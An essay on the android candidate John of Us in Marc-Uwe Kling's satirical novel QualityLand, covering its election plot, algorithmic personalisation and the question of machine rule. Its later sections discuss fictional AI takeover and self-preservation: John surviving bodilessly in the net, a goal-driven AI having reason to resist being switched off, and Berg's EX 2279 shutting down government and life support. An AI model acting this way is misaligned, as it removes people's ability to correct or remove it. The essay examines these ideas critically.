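# John of Us: the android presidential candidate in Marc-Uwe Kling's QualityLand

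## The novel and its election

John of Us is an android who runs for president in Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand* (2017), a satirical novel about a rich country where algorithms make most everyday choices. One of the two governing parties nominates him against a television chef who has become minister of defence. John wins but is assassinated before he can carry out his programme.

### The author and the books

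Kling, born in Stuttgart in 1982, came to fiction from the stage. He studied philosophy and drama in Berlin and has performed there since 2003 as a songwriter, poetry slammer and performer of *Kabarett*, the German tradition of political stand-up comedy. Before *QualityLand*, German readers knew him mainly for *Die Känguru-Chroniken* (2009, *The Kangaroo Chronicles*), about an idle anarchist who shares a flat with a communist kangaroo. His stage background also shows in *QualityLand*. The opening chapters are short, mostly dialogue, and tend to end on a punchline. The audiobook is a live recording that includes the audience's laughter.

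The Berlin house Ullstein published Marc-Uwe Kling's *QualityLand* in 2017 and the sequel, *QualityLand 2.0*, in 2020. Jamie Lee Searle's English translation of the first book also came out in 2020. *A portrait*, a page on Kling's website, puts the number of translations at twenty-four. In 2019, HBO ordered a television version from Mike Judge, the co-creator of *Silicon Valley*. HBO later scrapped it, as TheWrap reported in *Mike Judge Comedies ‘A5,’ ‘Qualityland’ Scrapped at HBO*.

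German buyers of the first novel chose between a light cover and a dark one. The story is the same in both, but the news items and advertisements that interrupt it differ, so two people can follow the same election with different headlines. The literary scholar Rassidakis (2024), in *Die dystopische Heiterkeit von Marc-Uwe Klings multimedialem QualityLand*, reads this as a hint that newsfeeds shape and reinforce a person's optimism or pessimism. Kling makes a smaller version of the joke in the front matter, a mock software update that lists a personalised newsfeed among its fixes.

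### The country

The novel opens with pages from a tourist guide that explain how QualityLand got its name. After the third "crisis of the century" in a decade, a panicking government called in management consultants, who decided that the country most needed a new name. Polls had shown that the old one inspired only nationalists with little money to spend. According to the guide, a new name would also free the country from some awkward historical obligations, because its army had once overshot the mark a little. An advertising agency supplied the name, new heroes and a new culture. Most readers will think of Germany. Salon Futura's *QualityLand*, a review of the English edition, guesses at either Germany or the European Union, and Kling never quite confirms either in these pages.

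The new national identity permits only superlatives, so people may not call QualityLand a special country, only the most special one. The agency also found surnames such as Müller and Schneider too medieval to attract high-tech investors. Every boy now takes as his surname the job his father held at the time of conception, and every girl takes her mother's. Tony Party Leader (Tony Parteichef) leads his party as his father did before him, and Conrad Cook (Conrad Koch), the television chef, is the son of a successful cook. As an android, John of Us has no parents, and he is the only candidate whose surname doesn't come from a parent's job. "Of Us" sounds much like a campaign slogan.

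Every citizen who signs up for the rating service also has a Level, a score computed from personal data. It began as a sorting routine that the dating company QualityPartner developed to match people faster. After the marketing department made the scores visible, users began competing over them, and banks, employers and public bodies were soon paying for access. The official scale goes up to 100. According to rumour, nobody is placed at 1 or 100, so that people at the bottom believe someone ranks below them and those at the top still see room for improvement. Users can look up their marks in forty-two categories, from income and genes to table manners. The company keeps the weighting secret, along with a supposed fifty-eight further categories. A high Level brings privileges such as faster service in restaurants and the power to turn a traffic light green with a snap of the fingers.

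Digital assistants make the remaining decisions. Marc-Uwe Kling's *Questions & Answers*, also on the author's website, describes the convenience: "Nobody is forced to make difficult decisions anymore". Peter Jobless (Peter Arbeitsloser), the scrap dealer at the centre of the novel's other plot, has named his assistant Niemand, German for "nobody", which lets Kling write that nobody listens to Peter and nobody makes his decisions for him. Niemand picks the restaurant, orders the burger and calls the car, and it also found Peter his friends. The mail-order company TheShop sends him goods he hasn't ordered because it has calculated that he wants them. Personalisation, the automatic choice of news, goods and contacts for each person from data about them, covers nearly everything in his day.

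Rassidakis cites another critic, Jacob Kelsch, who observes that the people of QualityLand are free to choose in principle but never do in practice, because the algorithms have already chosen for them. This makes it an odd country in which to hold an election, since voting is one of the few decisions citizens are still supposed to make themselves, and they are no longer used to making decisions.

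Kling calls the book a "funny dystopia", a label he coined at a mock press conference, filmed for YouTube, at which the journalists turn out to be robots and household appliances. A dystopia is a fictional society, often presented as ideal by its rulers, that the reader is meant to see as a warning. The regime may be openly oppressive, as in Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, or it may promise health and happiness and sometimes even deliver them, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Rassidakis groups *QualityLand* with Huxley's novel. However, Huxley's citizens owe their contentment to a drug and genetic manipulation, while Kling's give up their privacy and independence voluntarily, a difference that matters for the election plot.

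It is less obvious who holds power in such a place than in Bradbury. *Der Freiraum des Unbestimmten* (Müller, 2021) finds that in recent German novels about digital societies, control often lies with the corporations that own the data and no longer with elected institutions. Müller also cautions about the phrase "rule of the algorithms", noting that algorithms don't want anything, including to rule, but that people can use them as a means to power. This caution applies fairly well to the assistants and the Levels, but less well to John, since he is a machine running for office under his own name.

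His candidacy also draws on the older idea of technocracy, in which government decisions are justified by expert knowledge rather than by bargaining and voting among interests. QualityLand's schools have prepared children for something like it. Fifteen years before the story begins, the government replaced history lessons with lessons about the future, which teach that technology will easily solve every problem. A generation taught this might welcome a machine as president, or at least not find the idea absurd.

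Peter's own story begins when TheShop sends him an unwanted pink dolphin-shaped vibrator and refuses to take it back. He tries to return it with the help of the defective robots he was supposed to scrap but has secretly kept, and the quarrel grows into a matter of national importance.

### The contest and the nomination

Kling introduces the election through Martyn, a dim backbencher who is showing a group of schoolgirls round the parliament building. He tells them there are two large parties, the Quality Alliance (Qualitätsallianz) and the Progress Party (Fortschrittspartei). Both took new names to suit the new national identity. One girl, a history teacher's daughter called Tatjana, points out that they conveniently dropped adjectives such as "social", "Christian" and "democratic". The third party is called the Opposition Party, and its founders evidently never hoped to govern.

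The two large parties govern together and expect to continue. Germans call such an alliance a "grand coalition", which the superlative rule has turned into the grandest coalition. Martyn sees no problem with this, since both parties want the same thing, namely the best. Asked why he belongs to the Progress Party, he seems not to have considered the question before and answers that it is the biggest of the biggest parties. When Tatjana asks why turnout keeps falling, he replies that the government has dealt with the problem by no longer publishing the figures. He adds that politicians are now debating behind closed doors whether to keep the result secret as well. Tatjana comments that QualityLand, where banks can buy anyone's Level, has transparent individuals in an opaque system.

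The president is dying, and her doctors have calculated that she has exactly sixty-four days left, so the election is set for the day of her death to avoid a gap in office. Nobody in the scene finds this strange. The number seems chosen to suit a computer, since it is a power of two, like a surprising number of the quantities in these chapters. Peter can see 256 stars from where he stands, and he leaves a tip of thirty-two per cent.

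At the start Cook looks like the winner, with a very good chance of becoming president according to the polls that Martyn quotes. He is sixty-seven, newly appointed as defence minister, and famous from his years on television. He also owns a food empire, and every child knows his face from chocolate bars, breakfast cereal and jars of sausages. The girls watch from the visitors' gallery as he defends arms exports to the enemy that QualityLand's soldiers are fighting. He had promised in an earlier campaign to restrict those exports, but now argues, almost entirely in kitchen metaphors, that thousands of jobs depend on them. He finishes by pledging his party to the coalition, under his own leadership, and leaves to applause.

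Tony Party Leader, the Progress Party's candidate, is next. Tatjana remarks that his poll ratings are catastrophic, but Martyn says this doesn't matter, because Tony is about to commit the party to the coalition too. He explains that politics is quite predictable at its core, despite all the fuss on the surface.

Tony, a small, stout man, begins as predicted. After a pause for effect, he tells the house that the Progress Party is no longer available for a continuation of the grandest coalition. The chamber gasps. He puns on the proverb about the broth, saying that too much Cook spoils it. His own members laugh, and Martyn grins because he sees them laughing. Tony then gives up his own candidacy and, while the house is still in uproar, says he would like to introduce the new candidate. He nods to a good-looking, athletic man with brown hair and no particular age. One of the schoolgirls whispers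 that he is good-looking. "We call him John," says Tony, "John of Us!"

The chamber goes silent. Kling then reveals, in the last line of the chapter, that John is an android. Until then, the scene reads as an ordinary party coup in which a weak leader drops a partner and steps aside for someone more presentable, and the schoolgirl has judged the newcomer exactly as she would a human politician.

The silence makes sense because the Progress Party has nominated a machine for the highest office in the state, and machines in this country usually do service work. They drive the cars, deliver the parcels and plead with customers for good ratings. Waiters are still human, partly because androids spill the drinks and partly because people will work for tips. The law forbids repairing broken machines, since repairs would hurt sales, so they go to scrap presses like Peter's.

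### The campaign, the vote and the assassination

The party nominates an android because it wants to win the election. Salon Futura's reviewer writes that Tony and his colleagues turn to one "in desperation", which fits the opening scene, in which a candidate with hopeless ratings faces Cook, a rival whom every child recognises from the breakfast table. Tony could hardly compete with Cook on familiarity, so he presumably looked for a candidate with some other attraction. Nothing in the scene suggests that the party has come to believe in government by machine. Martyn, a party member, can't name a single thing it believes in, and any convictions in the campaign come from the candidate.

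Those convictions lean to the left. *Qualityland*, Publishers Weekly's review of the American edition, describes John as "a maximally intelligent, socialist-minded robot programmed for objectivity". Rassidakis writes that John has a humane programme and feels bound to use his superhuman abilities for the common good. Rassidakis also counts his diagnosis of society and his proposals for improving it as part of the novel's resistance to the system. In Rassidakis's reading, John is easily the most suitable candidate, since Kling portrays the human political elite as incompetent, self-important and corrupt without exception.

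Much of the joke lies in the awkward fit between "socialist-minded" and "programmed for objectivity". Technocrats usually claim office on the grounds that expert knowledge stands above party. John knows more than any human expert and has no career or fortune to protect, yet his objectivity leads him to a left-wing programme. Readers who share his politics can take this as a compliment to their views, while less friendly readers may wonder who programmed him. Either way, he is a strange candidate for the Progress Party, which had dropped the inconvenient adjectives that describe politics like his.

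John's campaign manager is a woman named Aisha, who belongs to the small crew around him in both novels. Rassidakis describes the John of the first book as a rather clumsy android, an AI in a body that humans steer, which helps explain why he needs her. He is plainly better at being right about policy than at getting elected, and he is running against Cook, whose face is on the voters' cereal. Rassidakis notes that John and Aisha are both clearly likeable, and that this inclines the reader to think an intelligent machine might run human affairs better than people do.

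For much of the race, voters seem to prefer Cook, a celebrity chef. Publishers Weekly's reviewer compares John with Cook, who can contradict himself within one sentence, and adds that there is "No need to guess who's leading the polls". Cook's lead outlasts the surprise of the nomination. John's intelligence and Cook's failings are both obvious, but for a long time neither helps John much.

John of Us still wins, and by an ordinary vote. Rassidakis stresses how unusual this is, because machines in science fiction normally take power by force. Kling makes fun of that convention early in the novel. In the chapter after the nomination, Peter and his girlfriend go to a musical about Hitler, where the android checking tickets, built to look like the dictator, tells them that androids have infiltrated society, hold all the key positions and will soon seize power. When Peter's girlfriend takes fright,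 the android says it was a little joke. Coming directly after the scene in parliament, the joke reads as a sly comment on that scene, since an android is indeed on his way to power in QualityLand, but as a party's nominee in an election.

John is assassinated soon after winning the election, before he has governed for a day. Kling therefore never has to show whether the humane programme would have worked, or how a president of superhuman intelligence would respond to resistance. Anyone who wants to treat the novel as evidence for or against rule by machines has only John's campaign and promises to go on.

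The presidency then goes to Tony Party Leader, whose ratings had been too poor for him to stand. In a news item from *QualityLand 2.0* that Rassidakis quotes, he praises the feeble outcome of a climate conference and promises to protect both the climate and the fuel industry. A trillionaire now wants to be president, according to the summary of a public reading from the sequel in TIB AV-Portal's *Lesung*. The end of the sequel hints that John has survived the attack as an AI without a body.

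## The satire of parties, voters and platforms

The simplest reading of *QualityLand* is as a satire of human politics in which John of Us makes everyone else look worse by comparison. Kling takes a recognisable election and adds one candidate who can't lie, knows more than anybody else and has nothing to gain. When even this candidate struggles, the fault must lie with the parties, the voters or the companies that tell voters what is going on.

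The BookBrowse review, which follows the election plot more closely than most, supports this reading. John expects to win because he can work out which programme would do the most good for everyone. His affluent backers begin to doubt their choice once it becomes clear that his policies redistribute wealth. The people who would gain from redistribution ignore politics and ask their digital assistants whom to vote for. Neither group asks whether John is right. He also looks like Bill Pullman, who played the president in the film *Independence Day*, and this probably helps him more than his calculations do.

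The governing parties do little to help voters. Jakob Kelsch, in a chapter of Aldenhoff, Edeler and colleagues' *Digitalität und Privatheit* (2019), describes a largely passive government whose main job seems to be helping companies increase their profits. When Peter Jobless demands the right to delete his online profile, a company representative cites Regulation 65,536, which parliament approved by an absolute majority. It gives companies the rights to personal data on the grounds that the companies, not the citizens, collected it.

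### Steering opinion without a censor

Rassidakis observes that citizens of QualityLand cannot really inform themselves or form their own opinions, because all news, advertising and products reach them already tailored to the individual. This happens even though no ministry bans newspapers or blacks out articles.

The social network Everybody has a profile of every citizen, including those who never signed up, and automatically adds whatever turns up about them online. Nearly every device in the home has a camera, even the lamps and alarm clocks. Software uses the profile to select the news, so people mostly see items that agree with what they already think. The result is usually called a "filter bubble", a term associated with the American activist Eli Pariser for the narrow range of information that remains when software sorts everything by a user's past behaviour.

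Kelsch distinguishes this from an echo chamber, in which people hear their own opinions back because they mostly talk to others who share them. Software produces the first, but in QualityLand the two are much the same because software also selects the people one talks to. Rassidakis notes that Kling's conspiracy theorists, xenophobes and technophobes never meet anyone who questions them. Citizens can also get a digital friend who has exactly their tastes and opinions and laughs at all their jokes. A service called "Books for you" rewrites even the classics to suit the customer, so they are unlikely to disturb anyone. It turns Kafka's *The Trial* into a brisk thriller that leaves no questions open.

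In one of the book's sharper jokes, a commenter who earns a fee for each comment he adds to these feeds explains that right-wing comments are quicker to write, because he needn't bother with spelling, grammar, facts or logic. He doesn't have to believe what he writes. If a careful comment takes an hour and pays the same as a rant that takes a minute, rants will fill the page, and anyone who judges public opinion by the comments will conclude that most of the country is furious. This puts John at a disadvantage, because his whole appeal rests on facts and logic.

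Advertising also runs through the news, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. In one report that Rassidakis quotes, a man runs amok after finding his beloved new car gone, and slogans for his home town and the car interrupt the account. The head of the country's big advertising agency wants to go further, with eight billion campaigns, one for each person on earth. In Kelsch's example of how such a campaign might sound, a digital friend called Ken tells a woman named Denise that she is awesome and that her dress suits her, then mentions a little jacket he has seen that would go with it. Kelsch calls this "nudging", Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for steering people's behaviour in a predictable direction without forbidding them anything.

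The assistants recommend presidential candidates in much the same way, by matching them to the user's supposed interests. Kelsch finds this worrying because nobody can see how the algorithms work, and they may be wrong or open to manipulation. Peter's parcel shows how they can go wrong. Years earlier, he had tried to photograph a famous actor and accidentally captured the dolphin vibrator in a sex shop's window display. TheShop's software treated the picture as evidence that he wanted one. An old man who explains the system to Peter tells him that the net adapts to its image of him rather than to Peter himself. Peter could see the mistake when he opened the box, but a voter who has ignored the campaign and follows a bad recommendation has no comparable way to notice the error.

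People with high Levels can also stop others from publishing their picture or mentioning their name online, and in the sequel some can have traces of their misdeeds deleted from the media. These perks let individuals censor what the public learns about them.

Kelsch does not think anyone in QualityLand set out to oppress the population. The companies collect data to sell things, and obedience is a side effect. The satire is therefore broader than an attack on a few villains, since everyone involved is only doing business or taking the convenient option. Kelsch also doubts that bubbles as tight as Kling's will form in real life, and cites research suggesting that people encounter opposing views online and partly choose what they read. Even in the novel the bubble is imperfect, since Peter meets Kiki, the hacker who becomes his girlfriend, by chance. Kling has probably exaggerated the mechanism,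 though the worry behind it is common.

### The reader's own newsfeed

The light and dark German editions make the reader a customer of the same system. Their page numbers are identical, so the two are easy to compare. According to Kelsch, around page 52 the light edition has a cheerful advertisement for a household robot, announcing that the sorcerer's apprentice has arrived, while in the dark edition the father of the killer robot is ready to talk to the press.

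The difference between the light and dark editions matters most for John. His campaign slogan, "Machines don't make mistakes", appears on page 79 of both. Six pages later, only the dark edition includes an item about a family that ordered a vacuum cleaner but received a combat robot, which attacked them. Readers of the light edition therefore have less reason to doubt the slogan, and they can't tell from their own copy that anything is missing.

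This is fairly crude personalisation. Readers choose a cover once, in a shop, and no software studies them first. They also all read the same main text, so they have more in common than QualityLand's voters do. But Rassidakis points out that the advertisements and headlines address the reader directly as a potential customer, and that anyone who wants to follow the plot has to read through them. This makes it hard for readers to feel entirely superior to Peter's neighbours.

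### "Only arguments"

John plans to win over these voters with what BookBrowse quotes as "the unforced force of the better argument". The phrase comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who used it to describe an ideal discussion in which nobody threatens, bribes or pulls rank and only good reasons change people's minds. Conrad Cook exposes the obvious weakness of this campaign strategy when he says that his opponent may have the better arguments, but they are only arguments, and Cook is right all the same.

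Cook concedes that John has the better arguments and loses nothing by it, because he treats being right as separate from having good reasons. A normal politician would deny the point, and John could then try to prove it. Against Cook, more evidence would only add to the arguments he has already granted. John can't embarrass him by exposing an inconsistency either, since Cook doesn't care about reasons. Cook relies on confidence instead. His line is absurd when written down, but it may sound like strength to an audience that has never had to weigh one view against another.

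Cook isn't interested in arguments at all. Kling could have given him a less stupid version of his remark, one that showed caution about John's arguments. Someone who loses an argument to a much cleverer opponent, especially a machine of superhuman intelligence, isn't necessarily wrong and might sensibly decline to change their mind on the spot.

The critics who discuss Cook at any length see Donald Trump in him. Rassidakis lists as similarities a successful earlier career, crude xenophobia, a limited vocabulary, aggression, corruption and a skyscraper called the "Kochtower". Kelsch sees the resemblance in Cook's manner and speech, especially his contradictions, and contrasts this irrationality with John's rationality. Kling also gives QualityLand a Department for Alternative Facts, using a phrase that one of Trump's advisers made famous in January 2017, eight months before the novel came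 out. But Cook is a serving minister who wants to continue the coalition, whereas Trump ran in 2016 as an outsider who had never held office. A populist from inside the established parties suits a satire of the whole political class better than a portrait of one man would.

John's own campaign is not entirely clean. A character in the novel says he needs the votes of the "Useless", the official term for people whose Level is below ten, and can reach them only through their emotions. He can't lie, but according to BookBrowse he can manipulate the algorithms to his advantage. He could also appear on several talk shows at once, though Kelsch says he refrains because it would unsettle the public. Even his slogan is close to company policy, since the head of TheShop tells Peter that the system must never admit an error, for fear of the economic damage. All this makes John a less reliable yardstick,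 but it also makes the satire of the election harsher, because even the one honest candidate can't rely on honesty alone.

### What Peter's protest changes

Kling tests the voters through John's campaign and also through an ordinary citizen's quarrel, Peter's with TheShop, and scholars disagree about the result. Kelsch is the most pessimistic about freedom. He argues that algorithms in practice make citizens' choices for them, even when they vote, and notes that anyone who departs from the norm risks losing Levels. He borrows the philosopher Beate Rössler's concept of "decisional privacy", meaning protection from unwanted interference in one's own choices, and reads Peter's story as a losing fight for it. The only organised resistance group, the machine breakers, also fails, and companies use it to sabotage their competitors.

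Peter reaches the head of TheShop and hands back the vibrator in person. The media take up his cause, and a wave of protest follows. He rises four Levels and gets an audience with the president. But the protest dies down, the companies carry on as before, and TheShop sends him the vibrator again.

In *Marc-Uwe Kling's QualityLand* (2022), Joscha Klüppel treats the "funny dystopia" as social and political commentary. According to Rassidakis, Klüppel argues that Peter's rise confirms the power of the system, and that the dolphin is so ridiculous that it undercuts the gesture of rebellion from the start. The point about Peter's rise seems right, because criticism poses little threat to a system that can reward its best-known critic with a better score, particularly if he accepts it.

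Phillip Knobloch is more hopeful. In *Demokratieerziehung in Qualityland* (2020), an educational reading of the novel, Knobloch credits Peter's resistance with "a certain contribution" to democratic education in QualityLand. Rassidakis finds this unconvincing because the citizens are so superficial and suggestible, and adds that Peter himself is soon using the system's services again. The protest also fades quickly, which supports Rassidakis's view. People who take up a cause because it is in their feed will presumably drop it when it no longer appears there. Knobloch's claim is modest, however, and may be truer of the novel's readers than of Peter's fellow citizens.

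### Reviewers and teachers

Most press reviewers treated the election as one part of a larger satire on consumer life. Kirkus Reviews (2019) praised the "pitch-black political satire" but mentioned John in only one clause, in a list of examples of the book's black humour. It also found the characters not particularly likeable and the narrative "a bit unhinged". Publishers Weekly called the book "spot-on satire" and found the relatively optimistic ending its least plausible feature. Rebecca Cook's *Surprise in the Post*, in the Literary Review, began with the gadgets, including a dating app that predicts what a couple's baby will look like. Broad Street Review's *A customized world—for whom?* treated the novel as a warning about algorithms in hiring, policing and medicine, and mentioned the election only in passing.

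BookBrowse's reviewer, who paid more attention to the politics, laughed from the first page but was also a little frightened because Kling's future seemed so close. The reviewer points out that winning voters through emotion and talking of "alternative facts" were already common in the United States.

The main complaint about the satire is that Kling explains too much. PS News (2023) objects that he often spells out a point the story has already made, and quotes the old man's lecture on how the internet was supposed to break up monopolies but created the biggest ones ever. The reviewer also uses a phrase of Peter's, saying the book is at times "too true to be funny". The criticism of over-explaining is fair for the old man's long speeches, but less so for the election scenes, where Cook dismisses rational debate in a couple of sentences and nobody explains the joke.

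German civic educators may have found the explanations useful. In 2023 the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) published a podcast series with its counterpart in the state of Saarland and a private agency. According to My Podcast Data's *Science Fiction trifft auf Realität*, each conversation starts from *QualityLand*, and Kling reads the extracts himself. One episode covers social scoring. Another covers disinformation and comes with classroom material in which pupils study the rhetorical tricks of people who spread it. The host, Jöran Muuß-Merholz, usually begins by asking guests what they would like to have from Kling's world. The author Thomas Ramge replied that nobody would really want it as described, but he admired Kling's eye for technical trends.

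The technology journalist Eva Wolfangel is the guest on *Künstliche Intelligenz*, bpb's episode on AI. She rather likes the idea of an assistant in her ear that reminds her who people are, but when she met people using such systems during her research, the encounters did not feel authentic to her. Muuß-Merholz then plays the old man's explanation of weak AI, strong AI and superintelligence, and asks whether it is science fiction or conspiracy theory. Wolfangel sees no sign of an AI that would decide by itself to wipe out humanity. She worries more about people who use AI for their own ends, above all for targeted lying, and about social media companies whose algorithms influence which subjects get wide attention. She also connects Peter's complaint that the system has removed the turn-offs from his path through life with news feeds that rarely show people anything that might change their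 minds.

Wolfangel is still fairly optimistic because of legislation. She says many people expected the big technology companies to ignore Europe's data protection law, but the companies took it seriously and some American states copied it. QualityLand's parliament had the same choice and passed Regulation 65,536.

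## Whether a machine president would be better or worse than a human one

A parliament that can pass Regulation 65,536 is a fairly good argument for government by machine. Kling gives readers plenty of reasons to want John of Us as president and, mostly in the sequel, some reasons to be relieved that he never took office.

### The case for John

John is able and public-spirited, and the human politicians around him are neither. Rassidakis contrasts him with the many artificial women in fiction, from the automaton Olimpia in E.T.A. Hoffmann's *Der Sandmann* (1816) to Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972). Technology produces the ideal woman in those stories, but in QualityLand, she remarks, it produces the ideal politician.

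Her main argument is that Kling makes John and Aisha likeable, which she takes as a hint that humanity would do better if an intelligent AI directed its fate instead of a god or a human being. She also notes that since Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Western fiction critical of technology has mostly dwelt on human arrogance and on inventions that nobody can restrain. Kling borrows the familiar idea of an AI that comes to rule the world but leaves out the arrogance and the apocalyptic war between people and machines.

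John's election strengthens the case for a machine president. He puts a programme to the voters and wins, so he escapes the usual complaint about benevolent dictators, that nobody asked for them. It is also fairer to compare him with the people who would otherwise hold the office than with a wise and honest human president, since the book has no such character. Anyone who thinks a machine shouldn't govern QualityLand has to explain what the country gains from Tony Party Leader, who becomes president after John's assassination.

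This argument is stronger for QualityLand than for machines in general, because Kling makes the human competition so weak. Sympathy for a character is also weak evidence that the character would govern well. Readers like Peter Jobless, a scrap dealer, without concluding that he should run the country.

The Border Mail's review *hailing from a land of superlatives* doubts that John is quite as able as he thinks. John has access to all the information and therefore believes he has all the answers. Sometimes he does seem to have them, but his manoeuvres often leave the people around him wondering. The reviewer calls him a "black box politician", whose decisions are visible but whose reasoning isn't, and can't tell how many moves ahead of or behind everyone else he is. If the people close to him can't judge this, voters have to take much of his competence on trust.

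The same reviewer wanted to find out whether John could have saved the system that Peter is fighting. John hints that democracy and the consumer economy are powerful tools that happen to be in the hands of "incompetent, masculine ninnies". More competent leaders might save them, or show that they could not be saved. Kling ends the book before readers can find out, which the reviewer considers its main disappointment. SF Encyclopedia's *Kling, Marc-Uwe* is less hopeful, saying that the election "seems unlikely to change anything for the better". That is hard on John's programme, but the presidency may well be too weak for any president to make much difference.

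### The E-ssias

In the ending of *QualityLand 2.0*, Kling hints that John has survived in the net as an AI without a body, and in this form he does not need to hold office. Rassidakis stresses the contrast between the clumsy android whom humans had to steer and his successor, who is invisible, acts independently and has no limits. The TIB AV-Portal summary of Kling's reading from the sequel mentions that all the drones have been behaving rather strangely lately, which may have something to do with him.

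By then some characters have made a religion of John. They call him the "E-ssias", from *Messias*, the German for Messiah, and prophesy his coming reign. In a passage that Rassidakis quotes, a believer announces that the singularity is near, meaning the moment when machine intelligence supposedly surpasses human intelligence permanently. The believer adds, "Recognise your fallibility. Recognise your wrong decisions. Trust in John of Us." People outside the sect also wonder whether he is still alive, and Kling changes the German equivalent of "God rest his soul" to "the net rest his soul".

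John resembles a god in some ways. Rassidakis notes that, compared with humans, he is all-knowing, all-powerful and everywhere at once, and that the attack on him has made him seem something of a martyr. His supposed death also starts a debate about theodicy, the problem of how a good and almighty God can allow evil.

But the believer's argument is bad. Everyone makes wrong decisions, but that doesn't mean everyone should trust John. Listeners would first have to judge that John makes fewer mistakes than they do, and the believer has just told them not to rely on their judgement. A more careful follower might reply that fallible people can still recognise someone who knows more, as patients do when they see a doctor. However, patients can ask for a second opinion or change doctors.

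Rassidakis can't place John on either side of the novel's conflict. She uses a distinction from the scholars Raffaella Baccolini and Tom Moylan, who separate a ruling order's story about itself from the counter-story of those who resist it. In older dystopias, religious awe usually belongs to one or the other. In George Orwell's *1984*, it surrounds Big Brother and supports the regime, while in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, it surrounds the saintly Maria, who leads the opposition. John's criticism of society puts him with the resistance, and he is a real alternative to the system's corrupt politicians. However, Rassidakis writes that if he took over the net, machines would dominate humans absolutely, which a resistance movement would hardly want. She adds that an AI with this much power wouldn't need a religion to keep it.

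She therefore thinks that Kling makes rule by an AI look attractive and that it would amount to complete domination. These views are compatible because a ruler can be wise and kind and still leave everyone else without a say. Readers who judge a government by its results will probably side with John, but those who think people should have a say even when they use it badly have reason to fear him, however good his policies are. QualityLand makes it easy to underrate this fear because its citizens have already stopped making most of their own decisions and might not notice losing a few more.

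### A ruler with nothing to gain

The novel's critics have left the argument for John largely untested. The argument is roughly that human politicians govern badly because they look after themselves and know too little, while John knows more than any of them and has no interests of his own. On this view, he would find the policies that are best for everyone and should therefore be free to carry them out.

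John has no fortune to enlarge and no relatives to promote, which is a considerable advantage in QualityLand, but pursuing any goal still gives him something like an interest. If he is bound to serve the common good and calculates that Conrad Cook would damage it, he has a reason to stay in office and to stop anyone from switching him off. The more sincere his commitment, the stronger that reason is. Human politicians often cling to power out of vanity, and their colleagues can sometimes shame them into leaving, but it is harder to see what would persuade a machine to leave if it stayed out of duty.

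The absence of selfish motives doesn't guarantee good conduct either. A guest on bpb's podcast about the novel says that real AI systems already lie convincingly because people have given them a target, although the systems gain nothing by it. The example doesn't fit John exactly, since he can't lie, but it shifts attention from his character to the people who set his goal.

Those people could do harm without meaning to. In *Der Einfluss technologischer Errungenschaften auf den gesellschaftlichen Stellenwert eines Individuums*, a thesis on *QualityLand* and another German dystopia, Maiste (2025) warns that developers who only want to build the best possible AI could accidentally create one that turns against humanity. Maiste, who is writing about AI in general, adds that an AI's principles might differ fundamentally from human ones and that nobody knows what its motives would be.

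Cornils's *Dark Mirrors?* describes a drastic example of machine rule from Sibylle Berg's novel *GRM: Brainfuck* (2019). In a near-future Britain, an AI called EX 2279, assigned to control the "surplus population", takes over. It saves the planet by switching off fracking plants and stock exchanges, but it also switches off the government and people's life support. It does none of this to enrich itself. John is a much friendlier machine, but *QualityLand*, unlike Berg's novel, doesn't show what he does with power.

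Even a well-meaning programmer would have trouble defining the common good. Imagine a tax that costs one rich household 1,500 a month and gives ten poor households 100 each. In money terms, the eleven households are 500 worse off overall. If money counts double when it goes to the poor, the benefit is 2,000 against a cost of 1,500, and the tax is a good idea. Superhuman intelligence would help to predict who gains and who loses, and perhaps to estimate how much difference the money makes to each of them. It wouldn't settle whether to add up the benefits or put the worst-off first. People argue about this in elections, and someone has to decide it before John can calculate which policy is best.

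QualityLand already has a formula of this kind, the Level, whose weighting the company keeps secret. John's formula would presumably be far less harsh in its effects, but citizens who couldn't inspect it would be in much the same position as now. His defenders reasonably reply that a machine's goals can at least be written down and published. John campaigns openly for redistribution, so voters know roughly whose interests he would put first.

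### What the voters agreed to

Elections let people choose a government and later remove it. John is elected, but because of the assassination, nobody learns whether voters could remove him. The election he wins is held only because the previous president is dying. Death eventually removes even the worst human rulers, but it might not remove an AI, and John may have survived his assassination.

His victory also gives him a narrower mandate than his admirers might wish. The voters chose an android with a body, a party and a campaign manager as their president, but they didn't vote to put an AI in charge of the net. Yet John might well need that control, which they never gave him, to keep his promises. In QualityLand, companies own the data and run the assistants that people rely on all day, so a president who wanted to redistribute wealth against the companies' wishes would probably not get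 far by signing laws.

A defender could answer that QualityLand's voters couldn't get rid of their existing rulers either. The two large parties planned to keep governing together whatever the result, and no one ever elected TheShop. This is a serious point, since it suggests that voters would lose less by trying John. Still, the existing rulers are several parties and companies with rival ambitions, and sometimes get in one another's way, as Tony does when he breaks up the coalition. An AI that controlled the whole net would have no such rivals.

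### The parcel as a test case

Peter's dispute with TheShop over a parcel shows what happens to a person when a system has no way to acknowledge its mistakes. Rosales and Suárez-Gonzalo use the title *Peter's Problem* to describe how difficulties created by automated decisions become personal ones. They also find in the novel a fear that data-driven systems threaten democracy. They write about everyday automation rather than John's candidacy, but the dispute works well as an argument about him too.

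TheShop's slogan is "We know what you want", but Peter says he doesn't want the dolphin vibrator it sent him. To take the parcel back, the company would have to concede that its system is wrong about him, which its head refuses to do. The only conclusion left is that Peter doesn't know what he wants. He would normally be the best witness on that subject, but his word counts for nothing, however often he repeats it.

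John's slogan, "Machines don't make mistakes", would put his critics in the same position. If John can't make mistakes, a citizen who objected to one of his policies as president must have misunderstood it and need a better explanation. The E-ssias believers have already turned this into a creed. The citizen would also find it harder than Peter to prove that there was a mistake, since anyone can see the dolphin in the box, while the effects of a tax reform take years to appear and have many other causes.

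Even a machine that decided 999 out of 1,000 cases correctly would get a thousand wrong in every million, and the people affected would need somewhere to complain. A government that had promised no mistakes would have little reason to set up a complaints office.

John's supporters can fairly object that he isn't TheShop. The company sends people things they haven't asked for and gives no reasons, while John argues in public and gains power only if the voters agree. Since he can't lie, he would also have to admit any mistake he knew about, whereas TheShop makes money by keeping quiet. This is a good defence of John as a candidate, but it works less well for mistakes he doesn't know about, particularly as a candidate who can't lie and campaigns on his own infallibility presumably believes in it. The defence also weakens after election day, because a president can stop arguing in public, and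 a bodiless AI in control of the net would never have to do so at all. John could have avoided part of the problem by claiming only to make fewer mistakes than Cook, which would have been much easier to defend.

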